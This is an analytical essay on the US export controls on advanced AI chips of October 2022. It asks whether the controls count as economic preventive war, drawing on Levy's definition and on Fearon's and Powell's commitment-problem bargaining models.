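# Export controls on AI chips as economic preventive war

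## The chip controls of October 2022 and what they restrict

The chip controls of October 2022 are United States trade rules that keep China from buying the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines it would need to make such chips itself. As export controls, they require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or services abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued them on 7 October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since. Some analysts see them as an economic form of preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival now because the rival will probably be stronger later. Whether that reading is fair depends a good deal on what the rules restrict and what officials wanted from them.

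### AI chips and the few firms that can make them

An AI chip is a processor for the enormous number of simple, mostly identical calculations needed to train and run an AI model. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two main types. Some chips, like Google's Tensor Processing Units, handle only very specific calculations, while others, like Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), do many sorts of mathematics in parallel. Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told the Associated Press that there is no fully agreed definition of an AI chip, so a regulator who wants to restrict them has to choose where to draw the line.

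Ordinary processors can do the same calculations as AI chips, but CSET's *AI Chips* estimated in 2020 that running an AI application on older AI chips or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more.

Even with the right chips, a developer needs thousands of them to train a large model. If a model takes 10^25 calculations to train, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, a single chip that performs 300 trillion calculations a second would need more than a thousand years. Finishing in 90 days would take about 4,300 such chips at full speed. Chips in a large cluster are often idle until data arrives, so at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, the developer would need about 11,000. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters almost as much as the speed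 of each chip. "Compute", the usual shorthand for this computing power, depends on how many chips a developer has and how good they are.

Very few firms can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia, a US company, designs the leading ones, and Fubon Securities estimated that it accounted for 95 percent of AI chip sales in China when the controls were introduced. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites that estimate and attributes much of Nvidia's dominance to CUDA, the software that programmers use to write for its chips. Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its designs. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the supply of the memory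 that goes into each AI chip.

TSMC in turn depends on its toolmakers. CSET found that US, Dutch and Japanese firms together control the market for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. A newcomer cannot get around this dependence quickly. CNAS reports that a new factory takes two to four years to build, even for experienced companies that can buy the machines.

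This concentration makes it possible to withhold AI chips from China. A government that wanted to withhold steel or wheat would have to persuade dozens of suppliers, but for AI chips it needs only a handful of companies in a few countries, most of which are US allies. Nearly all of these companies use US technology.

### Sullivan's speech of September 2022

President Biden's national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind the rule at a technology summit on 16 September, three weeks before it came out. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that a few families of technology would matter far more than the rest over the coming decade, and he listed computing first. He said US export controls had until then worked on a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced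 logic and memory chips, he said, the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

Under a sliding scale, China may buy better technology as American technology improves, so the gap stays about the same. The new aim sets no target size for the lead, so there is no point at which the United States has enough of one. A country can widen its lead by advancing faster or by slowing its rival, and Sullivan wanted to do both. The same speech promoted the CHIPS Act, with $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research.

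Sullivan also drew on the controls that the United States and its allies had placed on Russia earlier that year. He argued that these showed export controls could be "more than just a preventative tool", because they could also impose costs on adversaries and weaken their militaries over time. By "preventative" he seems to have meant keeping sensitive goods out of the wrong hands, which is a narrower idea than prevention in "preventive war". The aim he described, weakening a rival's military, is still similar to that of a preventive war, but he was talking about Russia, which was already at war.

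In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022), Wolf, a former Bureau official, called Sullivan's speech "transformational". He explained that Cold War export controls had a strategic purpose and were aimed at the Soviet bloc as a whole. From the 1990s, governments narrowed them to lists of items with an identifiable link to weapons. A chip was listed because, for example, it could survive radiation or worked at a frequency that military radar uses. Sullivan's approach reaches further upstream from weapons, to general computing power and the factories that make the chips. Wolf acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of uses for these goods are commercial.

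### The rule, part by part

Before the October rule, the Commerce Department had already told Nvidia and AMD, another US designer, to stop selling their best AI chips to China without a licence, in letters that became public on 1 September 2022. Critics objected that the lost sales would go to Chinese designers, who would then have the customers and revenue to catch up. CSIS agreed that a ban on chips alone would have been self-defeating. The October rule makes more sense as the rest of the plan, because it also blocks the ways China could replace the chips it can no longer buy.

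The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), requires a licence for a chip only if it meets two conditions. First, the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, must be at least 4,800. A chip reaches this threshold at 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Second, the chip must be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre chip at the time, narrowly met both conditions by the company's own specifications, with 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second.

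The data-exchange condition exempts chips that work alone. CSIS points out that China could still buy powerful processors for video game consoles, because nobody can easily connect thousands of them to train a large model. For chips above the threshold, the Bureau reviews licence applications under a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement is in effect a ban. The requirement applies to every buyer in China, including American companies with data centres there.

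The Bureau, under Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez, also meant to keep the threshold fixed. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), a transcript from 27 October, Paul Scharre of CNAS asked whether the threshold would rise as the best chips of the time became ordinary. Estevez answered that it was a floor and that he expected to keep it there. If the threshold stays fixed while American chips improve, the gap between the best American chips and those China may buy grows with every generation, which is how the rule pursues "as large of a lead as possible."

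The rules treat supercomputers separately, because a buyer could try to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and the space is about that of a room ten feet high and 65 feet square.) Ten thousand chips of 20 teraflops each, at 32-bit precision, would qualify if they fit in that space. Sellers need a licence for a range of chips and computers, including many below the main threshold, if they know the goods will go into such a machine in China.

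The rule then turns to Chinese chipmaking. It puts certain advanced manufacturing tools under licence for all of China, and it goes further for factories that work at an advanced level. If a factory in China makes any of the following, a supplier needs a licence to send it anything at all that falls under US export law:

- logic chips (the kind that calculate) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of that generation
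- DRAM, or working memory, at 18 nanometres or below
- NAND flash, or storage memory, with 128 layers or more

A smaller nanometre figure means a newer generation of chip. Factories owned by US or allied companies get case-by-case review, while Chinese-owned ones face the presumption of denial. Suppliers also need a licence for parts that would help China build its own chipmaking tools. Older generations of chip remain unrestricted, and Estevez told the CNAS audience that he had no problem with Chinese chips for washing machines and car airbags.

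Some of the controls cut into capabilities China already had. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had just reached mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel. CSIS read the factory restrictions as an attempt to shut down that production line and so push China's chipmaking below its existing level, a stronger aim than slowing its rise.

Chip-making machines need people to tune and repair them, and many of those people were Americans. The rule therefore bars "US persons", a legal term covering both individuals and companies, from shipping, arranging shipments of or servicing items for advanced chip factories in China without a licence, even when the items themselves fall outside US export law. Estevez said he was targeting the people who make decisions and work the production lines, not billing clerks. When a reporter asked how many Americans had left their jobs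 in China as a result, he did not know.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A Chinese company could otherwise avoid these controls by having its chips made in a third country, so the Bureau used the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The October rule added two versions, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, and widened a third to cover 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the government's register of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements.

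A hypothetical company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip that performs 350 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 5,600, and exchanges data at 640 gigabytes a second. The company is not on the Entity List. It sends the design to TSMC, which makes the chips in Taiwan and ships them to Shenzhen. Neither firm is American, the chips never enter the United States, and in September 2022 the sale is lawful.

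From 21 October, when this part of the rule took effect, TSMC has to apply three tests. The first is whether American technology or software went into the chip, or whether the factory's key equipment derives from it. The chip meets this test because every advanced chip factory in the world uses American tools. The second is whether the chip meets both performance conditions, which it does. The third is whether TSMC knows that the chip is going to China, and its customer is in Shenzhen. The chip is therefore subject to US export law, and TSMC needs a licence that Washington intends to refuse. If TSMC shipped anyway, it would risk losing access to the American equipment it cannot do without. Estevez used almost the same example at CNAS to explain the rule.

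If the designer slows the chip's data exchange to 400 gigabytes a second, the chip falls below the main threshold, and TSMC may ship it unless the company knows the chip will go into a supercomputer or to one of the 28 listed organisations. The Bureau tightened the controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

The controls' reach was also limited because the Dutch and Japanese governments had not yet imposed matching rules on their own toolmakers. Estevez said only American companies made the 11 or so tools on the new list, but he conceded that ASML or Tokyo Electron could eventually develop substitutes. He called the decision to act alone a "down payment" that would show allies the United States was ready to bear costs of its own.

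### The reasons officials gave

The main stated reason for the controls was military. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics" and to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming. The Bureau also cited its use in weapons design, including calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The US had already imposed restrictions in 2015 over two Chinese supercomputers with American processors, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, because officials believed they were used for nuclear weapons work.

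In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler said that China used these capabilities "to monitor, track, and surveil their own citizens".

The controls apply to all of China because American officials had struggled to restrict sales to its military alone. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, the university bought them through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the armed forces access to the best civilian technology, made the distinction between military and civilian buyers even harder to enforce.

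The Bureau also treated the matter as urgent and skipped the usual public comment period. In the interview with Schneider and Zhang, Wolf said he suspected that the Bureau also wanted to avoid giving companies advance warning, because they would have rushed goods to China before the deadline.

Estevez denied that the controls were meant to cause the "economic destruction" of China. "Our actions are purely about national security," he told the CNAS audience. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment pressed him on this, since the damage to China's economy was foreseeable and might well exceed the damage to its military. Estevez replied that such effects could be a consideration, but that national security would trump them. On his account, then, the government knew about the economic harm and accepted it as a side effect.

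He was less clear about what would end the controls. Early on he said his review of China policy would finish "when the Chinese change their behavior". Later, when a reporter asked what China would have to do, he said his job was to protect technology, not to change China's behaviour. Under the first answer, the controls would be a bargaining tool, lifted in return for better conduct. Under the second, they would stay whatever China did, and their purpose would be to keep China weaker than it would otherwise be.

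Asked about deterrence, Estevez described export controls as a way to shape behaviour and compared them to "phase zero", which was American campaign planners' term for the stage before any fighting. Planners can hope that phase zero makes the later phases unnecessary, or they can use it to prepare for them. It is an open question which of these better describes denying China computing power, and whether that denial should be called preventive war at all.

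## What preventive war means and whether export controls fit

Political scientists usually use "preventive war" to mean military action. Jack Levy of Rutgers University, who has worked on the idea since the 1980s, defines it in *Preventive War* (2011) as a strategy of using military force "to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states". He sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". Leaders who adopt the strategy expect a rival to grow stronger relative to their own country. They fear that the rival will then demand more, that they will have less leverage to refuse, and that a later war would go worse for them than one fought now.

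Levy calls the particular quarrel between the two states secondary to the question of power, and Scott Silverstone, who also studies preventive war, contrasts such wars with conflicts over concrete issues. Two governments can settle a border dispute by agreeing on where to draw the line, but if the dispute is about one country's growth, the only thing that country can concede is its growth.

The decline can be purely relative. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), points out that a state that is itself growing stronger may still have reason to act if its adversary is growing faster. The rival also doesn't have to be on course to overtake the state. A smaller shift can be enough if it crosses some threshold, most clearly when the rival acquires its first nuclear weapon. In 1904, Japan went to war with Russia partly because the trans-Siberian railway was nearly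 complete and would let Russia project far more power into East Asia.

Levy is wary of treating preventive war as a type of war. He could think of no case in which the preventive motive alone was enough to cause a war, so he treats it as one cause among several and uses the label only for wars in which it was the main one. The same caution makes sense for export controls, since officials gave several reasons for them too.

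### Preemption, deterrence and sanctions

People often confuse prevention with preemption, which means striking first because the other side is about to attack. Levy illustrates the difference with two Israeli strikes. Israel bombed Egyptian airfields in 1967 to preempt an attack it thought was coming. It bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, when no attack was imminent, because it worried about what Iraq might be able to do years later. A preempting state may not want war at all but believes one is coming anyway, while a preventing state wants war now, or at least prefers it to the war it expects later. American officials did not claim in October 2022 that a Chinese attack was imminent, so preemption is not a plausible description of the chip controls.

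A state that relies on deterrence leaves its rival's capabilities alone and threatens punishment if the rival uses them. The United States imposed the chip controls without waiting for China to do anything.

Coercive sanctions are a closer comparison, because they also work through trade. *International Economic Sanctions* describes their logic as imposing economic costs on a target until those costs exceed what the objectionable policy is worth to it. The sender uses this pressure to get a demand met, and because it also loses trade, it has good reason to hope the target gives in quickly. Technology denial, by contrast, is meant to keep the goods from the target, so ending it quickly would defeat its purpose.

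Levy never sets out a checklist, but his definition gives four marks to look for:

1. The state expects power to shift against it.
2. Its leaders reason that it is better to act now than later.
3. The target is what the rival will be able to do, whatever its conduct so far.
4. The state uses military force.

Some scholars define prevention more loosely. Levy cites Jonathan Renshon, who counts threats to a state's prestige, and Paul Schroeder, who includes wars fought to rescue a collapsing international order. Levy objects that such definitions group too many different things together. These definitions broaden the range of threats that can prompt a preventive war, but they still require fighting.

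### Did Washington expect to lose ground?

Sullivan's 2022 demand for "as large of a lead as possible" makes most sense if he worried that the lead would shrink. That worry fits what Bradford, Li and Waxman describe in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (2025) as the usual account of American policy, in which the United States restricts China's access to key technology to keep its edge and to blunt China's military expansion and regional ambitions.

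One difficulty is that China was far from overtaking anyone in advanced chips in 2022, when its best maker of logic chips was eight years behind Intel. Levy suggests in a 1987 article that a state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing opponent has less incentive for prevention, because it faces no immediate threat to its position. The best answer is probably that officials feared that AI could bring a sudden jump in military power, and that a country well behind in chips could still have enough of them to make the jump.

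It is also unclear what kind of power was at stake. Levy's definition concerns military power, and the official case for the controls was mainly military. But CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes the controls as an effort to maintain US leadership in the chip sector, which is partly a commercial goal. Levy leaves open whether declining states worry most about armies, economies or technological breakthroughs. Computing power contributes to all three, so Washington did not have to choose among these concerns, and outsiders have trouble telling which came first.

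### Better now than later

According to the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), the case for keeping or tightening the controls, as made by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei among others, depends on a forecast that transformative AI will arrive within two to three years. If it does, the number of chips China has during those years is what matters. If it takes much longer, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have encouraged it to do so. ICLE warns that the controls could then backfire.

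American leverage is also likely to fade, because it exists only while China depends on American equipment, and China is working hard to end that dependence. A government that expects to lose its leverage anyway has a reason to use it early, which is recognisably the reasoning Levy describes.

The resemblance is limited because, in Levy's account, a state fights now to avoid a worse war later. Some American officials may have had a war over Taiwan in mind, but their public case for the controls rested only on the belief that China would be harder to slow down later. Washington has not followed even this reasoning consistently, since it later opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, which a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing called six times better than the best chip then available to China.

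### Capability or conduct

Export controls fit the capability part of the definition much more closely. Steinfeld (2025) writes that the Biden administration saw chip restrictions as key to hampering China's technical development and, by extension, its military capabilities. The rule covers civilian as well as military users, so a hospital in Chengdu needs a licence for an advanced chip just as an army laboratory does.

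If Beijing had abolished military-civil fusion and opened its supercomputing centres to American inspectors the day after the rule came out, nothing in the rule would have required the Bureau of Industry and Security to approve any chip exports. The Bureau cited Chinese conduct, including surveillance and weapons design, as a reason for the controls, but it never made a change in that conduct a condition for lifting them. The main evidence to the contrary is Estevez's remark that his review of China policy would finish "when the Chinese change their behavior", which he contradicted at the same event.

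Two older embargoes show how much this matters. In 1986, the US Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa and set out in the law how its government could end them. The government had to free Nelson Mandela and other political prisoners and meet most of a short list of other conditions, such as lifting the ban on opposition parties and repealing central apartheid laws. President George H. W. Bush lifted the sanctions in July 1991 after deciding that South Africa had done enough. Complying did not weaken South Africa, and Congress had not wanted it to.

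The other case is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. It began work around 1950 and had no equivalent list of conditions. Its members shortened the embargo lists when relations improved and tightened them when relations worsened, so Soviet conduct had some influence. But they kept the embargo itself for as long as the Soviet Union was a rival, and disbanded the committee only in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds CoCom similar enough to the present controls to draw lessons from it, but acknowledges several differences.

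The October rule looks far more like CoCom. A Chinese leader who wanted to comply would have trouble working out how, short of giving up on advanced computing.

### No force, and what remains of "war"

The controls plainly fail the last test. An American official refuses a licence and the seller keeps its chips, without anyone firing a missile or boarding a ship. The restrictions on supplying and servicing Chinese factories come closest to doing damage, because they cut into production that already existed. Even then, China keeps its buildings and machines and is free to replace what it can no longer buy.

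In a footnote to the 2011 essay, Levy lists ways to forestall decline other than preventive war, such as covert action, arms build-ups, alliances, "other forms of containment" and economic revitalization. "The aim is the same," he writes, but preventive war "refers only to forceful military responses to military threats". By his definition, the chip controls are not preventive war, even if their purpose is preventive.

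International law makes a similar distinction between armed force and economic pressure. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, and lawyers usually read "force" as armed force. In 1945 Brazil proposed extending the ban to economic measures, but the conference that drafted the Charter rejected the idea. Article 41 lists interrupting economic relations among the measures "not involving the use of armed force" that the Security Council may order.

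The International Court of Justice took a similarly permissive view in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The Court declined to treat an American trade embargo as a breach even of the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, a rule that covers more than the use of force. A government can still break a trade treaty by restricting exports, and China complained to the World Trade Organization about the chip controls in December 2022. But a breach of trade law does not entitle a state to respond with force, because the right of self-defence recognised in the Charter is a right against armed attack.

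Suppose the US Navy had instead blockaded China's ports to keep AI chips out. China might have ended up with the same number of chips as under export controls, but it would have had a strong claim to use force in response, because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes a blockade of ports by another state's armed forces.

Commentators have still used the language of war. *Circuits of War*, an essay in New Left Review, quotes Martin Wolf of the Financial Times, who called the controls "an act of economic warfare" and said their aim was clearly to slow China's economic development. The essay also includes the historian Chris Miller's much milder comparison to "throwing sand in the gears". Bradford and colleagues write that the United States "dropped an economic bomb on China", but they also argue that the two countries are fighting much of this rivalry through law.

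Historians use "economic warfare" as a technical term. In *Key issues in economic warfare*, Harrison explains that in the twentieth century it meant weakening an enemy's war effort by disrupting its supplies. Usually, a war was already under way. In a draft introduction to a volume on economic warfare since 1688, Harrison finds that economic measures are ineffective without conventional warfare or a credible threat of it.

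*The American Way of Economic Warfare* proposes a wider definition of economic warfare for the Cold War, one that covers everything the United States did to increase its power relative to the Soviet Union, including positive initiatives as well as restrictions. Sullivan's pairing of chip controls with subsidies for American factories would count under this definition. Much ordinary industrial policy would count too, so meeting the definition is little help in judging whether anyone is at war.

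### Containment, nonproliferation or a small yard

If "preventive war" is the wrong name for the export controls, there are several alternatives, and China's government prefers "containment." *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* (Farrell and Newman, 2023) reports that Xi Jinping accuses the United States of a campaign to encircle, suppress and contain China.

Some scholars agree with at least part of this. Chen (2025), in *U.S. Export Control Policies on China's Semiconductor Industry*, a thesis from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, describes the controls as "preventive containment" by a leading power that wants to delay a power transition. Chen's best evidence is that the policy began with restrictions on particular companies, then grew to cover technology, capital and skilled people, and drew in allies. A government worried only about a few weapons programmes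 would not obviously need such broad controls.

Plain "containment" is a poor fit because the Cold War version was mostly about stopping Soviet expansion, while the chip controls limit what China can build inside its own borders. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* makes a similar distinction, describing a shift from defensively containing China's rise to offensively cutting off its access to advanced technology. It models the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other chooses the best available reply, and argues that Washington is using its lead in chips to force difficult trade-offs on Beijing. Chen's term "preventive" covers this difference, and Levy's first three marks support the same term.

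Nonproliferation is a more flattering comparison for Washington. Governments have long used export licences to keep dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) away from nuclear and missile programmes. Advanced chips are dual-use, and the Bureau cited nuclear weapons calculations when it issued the rule.

But nonproliferation normally involves a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that renounce nuclear weapons keep a right to civilian nuclear technology. The chip rule offers China no such bargain. It also singles out a country that has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and it restricts a technology whose uses are overwhelmingly commercial. The rule uses the methods of nonproliferation to preserve one country's lead over another, whereas a nonproliferation regime tries to keep the number of countries with a weapon small.

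The Biden administration described its approach as "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few technologies while ordinary trade continued. GIS Reports' *The escalating chip war between China and the West* quotes Sullivan saying in April 2023 that the objective was "not autarky" but resilient and secure supply chains. CNAS's *China Goes on the Offensive in the Chip War* (2023) also describes a strategy of denying China "a limited group of advanced semiconductors". This is a reasonable description, because China could still buy older chips and nearly everything else America sells, and a government trying to wreck the Chinese economy would have started with broader restrictions.

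The controls cover more than the phrase "small yard" suggests, however. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* objects that they also restrict chipmaking equipment, which every kind of semiconductor requires. It predicts that the controls will cripple American toolmakers, and cites a New York Fed study from April 2024 that found significant costs at home. That prediction may be too pessimistic, but the objection about breadth seems right. AI chips are themselves general-purpose goods, so a shortage will affect a country well beyond its armed forces.

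A narrow policy can still be preventive. Israel's 1981 strike, a standard example of preventive force, hit one Iraqi reactor and left the rest of the country's economy alone. "Small yard, high fence" is a reply to Martin Wolf's charge that the aim was to slow China's whole economy, but not to the charge that Washington wanted to keep a rival from becoming stronger.

"Preventive" is a fair description of the controls but "war" is not, and even for "preventive" there is some doubt about how far "better now than later" reasoning drove them and how much weight to give the other motives. "Economic prevention", the use of trade restrictions to stop or slow a rival's expected rise without force, describes the October rule better than "economic preventive war" does. Levy's work allows for prevention by economic means. In 1987 he wrote that alliances treat only the symptoms of a future threat, while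 military action sometimes offers hope of reaching its source, and added in parentheses that the true sources are often economic.

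## Why a shift in power can cause war, and what slowing it changes

A government that fears a rival's growth could also try to make a deal with it. War kills people and destroys wealth, so some division of what the two sides are disputing should leave both better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon proved that such a deal exists under very broad conditions. To explain a war between rational governments, one therefore has to show why they failed to reach a deal.

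Fearon found essentially two reasons states go to war. Leaders may misjudge each other, because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has reasons to bluff. They may also fight even when they judge each other accurately, because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its greater strength later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Fearon argues that it drives preventive war.

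Suppose two countries divide a prize worth 1 each year, such as influence over a region. Each values next year's prize at 90 percent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The stronger country would win a war with probability 0.7, the winner would keep the prize for good, and the war would cost each side 1. Fighting is then worth 7 − 1 = 6 to the stronger country and 3 − 1 = 2 to the weaker one. These add up to 8 rather than 10 because the war destroys 2. Both countries do at least as well as they would by fighting if the stronger one gets between 60 and 80 percent of the prize each year.

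Now suppose the two countries will be evenly matched next year. The weaker one might promise, even sincerely, to leave the stronger with its old 70 percent. But from next year fighting would be worth 4 to the weaker country, while its 30 percent would be worth only 3, so it could demand more and the other side would have to give way. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) compares this to a contract dispute. Both parties save money if they go to arbitration instead of court, but only if the loser can't ignore the ruling, and governments have no arbitrator above them to enforce one.

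Fearon's main illustration is 1914, when German leaders watched Russia's army grow and feared what would follow. Without invading anyone, a stronger Russia could hurt Germany by pushing harder in the Balkans, which Germany's ally Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with at some risk to its own survival. Russia had good reason to promise restraint, since that might have spared it an attack, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". On his account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack. He doesn't claim that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and the fear made them more willing to gamble, which fits Levy's view that the preventive motive is rarely enough on its own.

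### The condition for war

A simple version of Fearon's model gives an exact answer to how large a shift has to be. It needs quite a few assumptions:

- Two states, each acting as a single calculating unit, divide a prize worth 1 in every period, for ever. They can split it in any proportion, but neither can receive less than nothing or more than the whole, and neither can borrow against later periods.
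- Both value a payoff next period at d times the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1. Neither likes or dislikes risk for its own sake.
- The declining state would win a war with probability p now, and with probability p − s in every later period. Both states know these figures and neither can change them.
- The winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good. Fighting costs the declining state c, counted once and in the same units as the prize, and it costs the rising state something too.
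- In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war.
- No promise about later periods binds anyone.

A prize of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − d) in total. If the declining state fights now, it can therefore expect

p/(1 − d) − c.

If it waits a period, its chance of winning is lower and fighting is worth only

(p − s)/(1 − d) − c.

The rising state makes the offers, so from the next period onwards it will give the declining state just enough to keep it from fighting. Peace from then on is therefore also worth the second amount to the declining state, provided that amount isn't negative.

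Suppose the rising state offers a share x today. A declining state that accepts gets x now, plus d times the second amount. It will accept only if the total is at least what it could get by fighting now, so the smallest share that keeps the peace is

x = p + ds/(1 − d) − (1 − d)c.

The first term, p, is the share the declining state's present strength would earn it. The middle term is compensation for everything it will lose in later periods by being weaker. The last term is what it saves by delaying the cost of a war for one period, so it will accept a little less.

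The rising state can offer at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. If x is greater than 1, no offer is enough and the declining state attacks. The rising state will have more later, but it can't use those future gains to make a larger offer now. Fearon states the same condition in terms of the rising state's chances of winning.

### Fast shifts, slow shifts and a control that lapses

With d = 0.9, p = 0.7 and c = 1, a sudden shift of 0.2 requires x = 0.7 + 1.8 − 0.1 = 2.4. The declining state would need more than twice the entire prize to stay at peace, so there is war. If the same shift is spread over five periods, at 0.04 a period, the declining state needs only 0.7 + 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.96 in the first period. The rising state can offer this because it is just under the entire prize, and the amount needed falls after that.

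The table gives the share the declining state needs in each period to stay at peace. In the last column, an export control delays the shift in power for five periods and then ends all at once.

| Period | Sudden shift of 0.2 | Same shift over five periods | Control holds, then lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
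| 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| 6 onwards | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the first two columns, the declining state ends up in the same place, with an even chance in a war and 40 percent of the prize, but it gets there at different speeds. If the shift is slow, the rising state can compensate the declining state for each small step as it happens. If the shift is sudden, the rising state has to provide all the compensation in a single period.

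Slowing the shift a little isn't enough, though. A shift spread over two periods still requires 1.5 in the first, and one spread over four requires 1.05, which is still slightly too much. With these numbers, the declining state can accept a shift of at most about 0.044 a period, so a control that slowed the rival by half would delay the loss of power without removing the reason for war.

The last column is awkward for supporters of export controls. While the control holds, power doesn't shift, and 60 percent is enough to satisfy the declining state. But in the last period before the control lapses, the declining state faces the same jump of 0.2 as at the start and again needs 2.4. The control delays the jump by four periods but doesn't change the condition for war. If the control had instead loosened in five equal steps, the declining state would have needed 0.96 at most.

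The rising state can't solve this by making extra concessions early, because the declining state can't commit to keeping the peace either. If the rising state hands over extra in the four quiet periods, the declining state still has those gains when the fifth comes, and fighting is still worth 6 to it.

The result depends on the declining state seeing the lapse coming, so the danger comes from controls whose end is foreseeable. If smugglers or engineers defeat the control unnoticed, power has already shifted by the time the declining state's leaders find out. Their chance of winning is then 0.5, fighting is worth 4 to them, and they have no shift left to prevent.

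Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, studies shifts that play out over any number of periods and finds that even fairly slow ones can cause war if they persist. He also finds that the war may come only after a delay, so a few peaceful years under the chip controls would be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

### What a war would cost, and who sets the terms

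The sudden shift need not cause war if fighting would be ruinous. If c is 20, as it might be between nuclear powers, fighting does the declining state harm equal to twice the value of the whole prize. The formula then gives 0.7 + 1.8 − 2 = 0.5, which the rising state can easily concede.

Even that overstates how much the rising state must concede. The formula assumes that the rising state can later reduce its rival's payoff to the value of a war, which would be 5 − 20 = −15, but a share of the prize can't be negative. A declining state that never received any of the prize would get 0, while fighting now would give it 7 − 20 = −13. It would therefore keep the peace even if it was offered nothing. With this correction, the sudden shift of 0.2 stops causing war once c reaches 6.

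War also becomes less likely if the declining state has more say over the terms. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes every demand and so keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell instead considers the most a rising state could credibly promise, which is the whole prize this period and, in later periods, everything except what it could get by fighting. If each side loses 1 by fighting, the rising state could get 4 from a war after the shift, so its best promise is worth 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 6.4 to the declining state, more than the 6 that state would get by fighting now. A sudden shift of 0.2 therefore doesn't have to end in war, but a shift of 0.25 does, because the best promise is then worth only 5.95.

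Powell's general rule is that war follows when the shift in power in a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize once each side has what it could get by fighting. The more a war would destroy, the larger the surplus, and the larger the shift two states can get through peacefully. He shows that the same mechanism also makes bargaining fail in other cases, such as disputes over land that is itself a source of military strength.

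He also describes how war can start without any shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a government may decide that one war would be cheaper. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the United States had to maintain its nuclear advantage indefinitely, "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A lead in AI that Washington has to pay to maintain every year could create a similar temptation, though refusing licences is cheap compared with maintaining a nuclear arsenal.

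### When the rival chooses to grow

In the model, power shifts regardless of what anyone does. That is a reasonable assumption for population growth or the spread of industry, but a poor one for a weapons programme or a chip factory, which a government decides to build.

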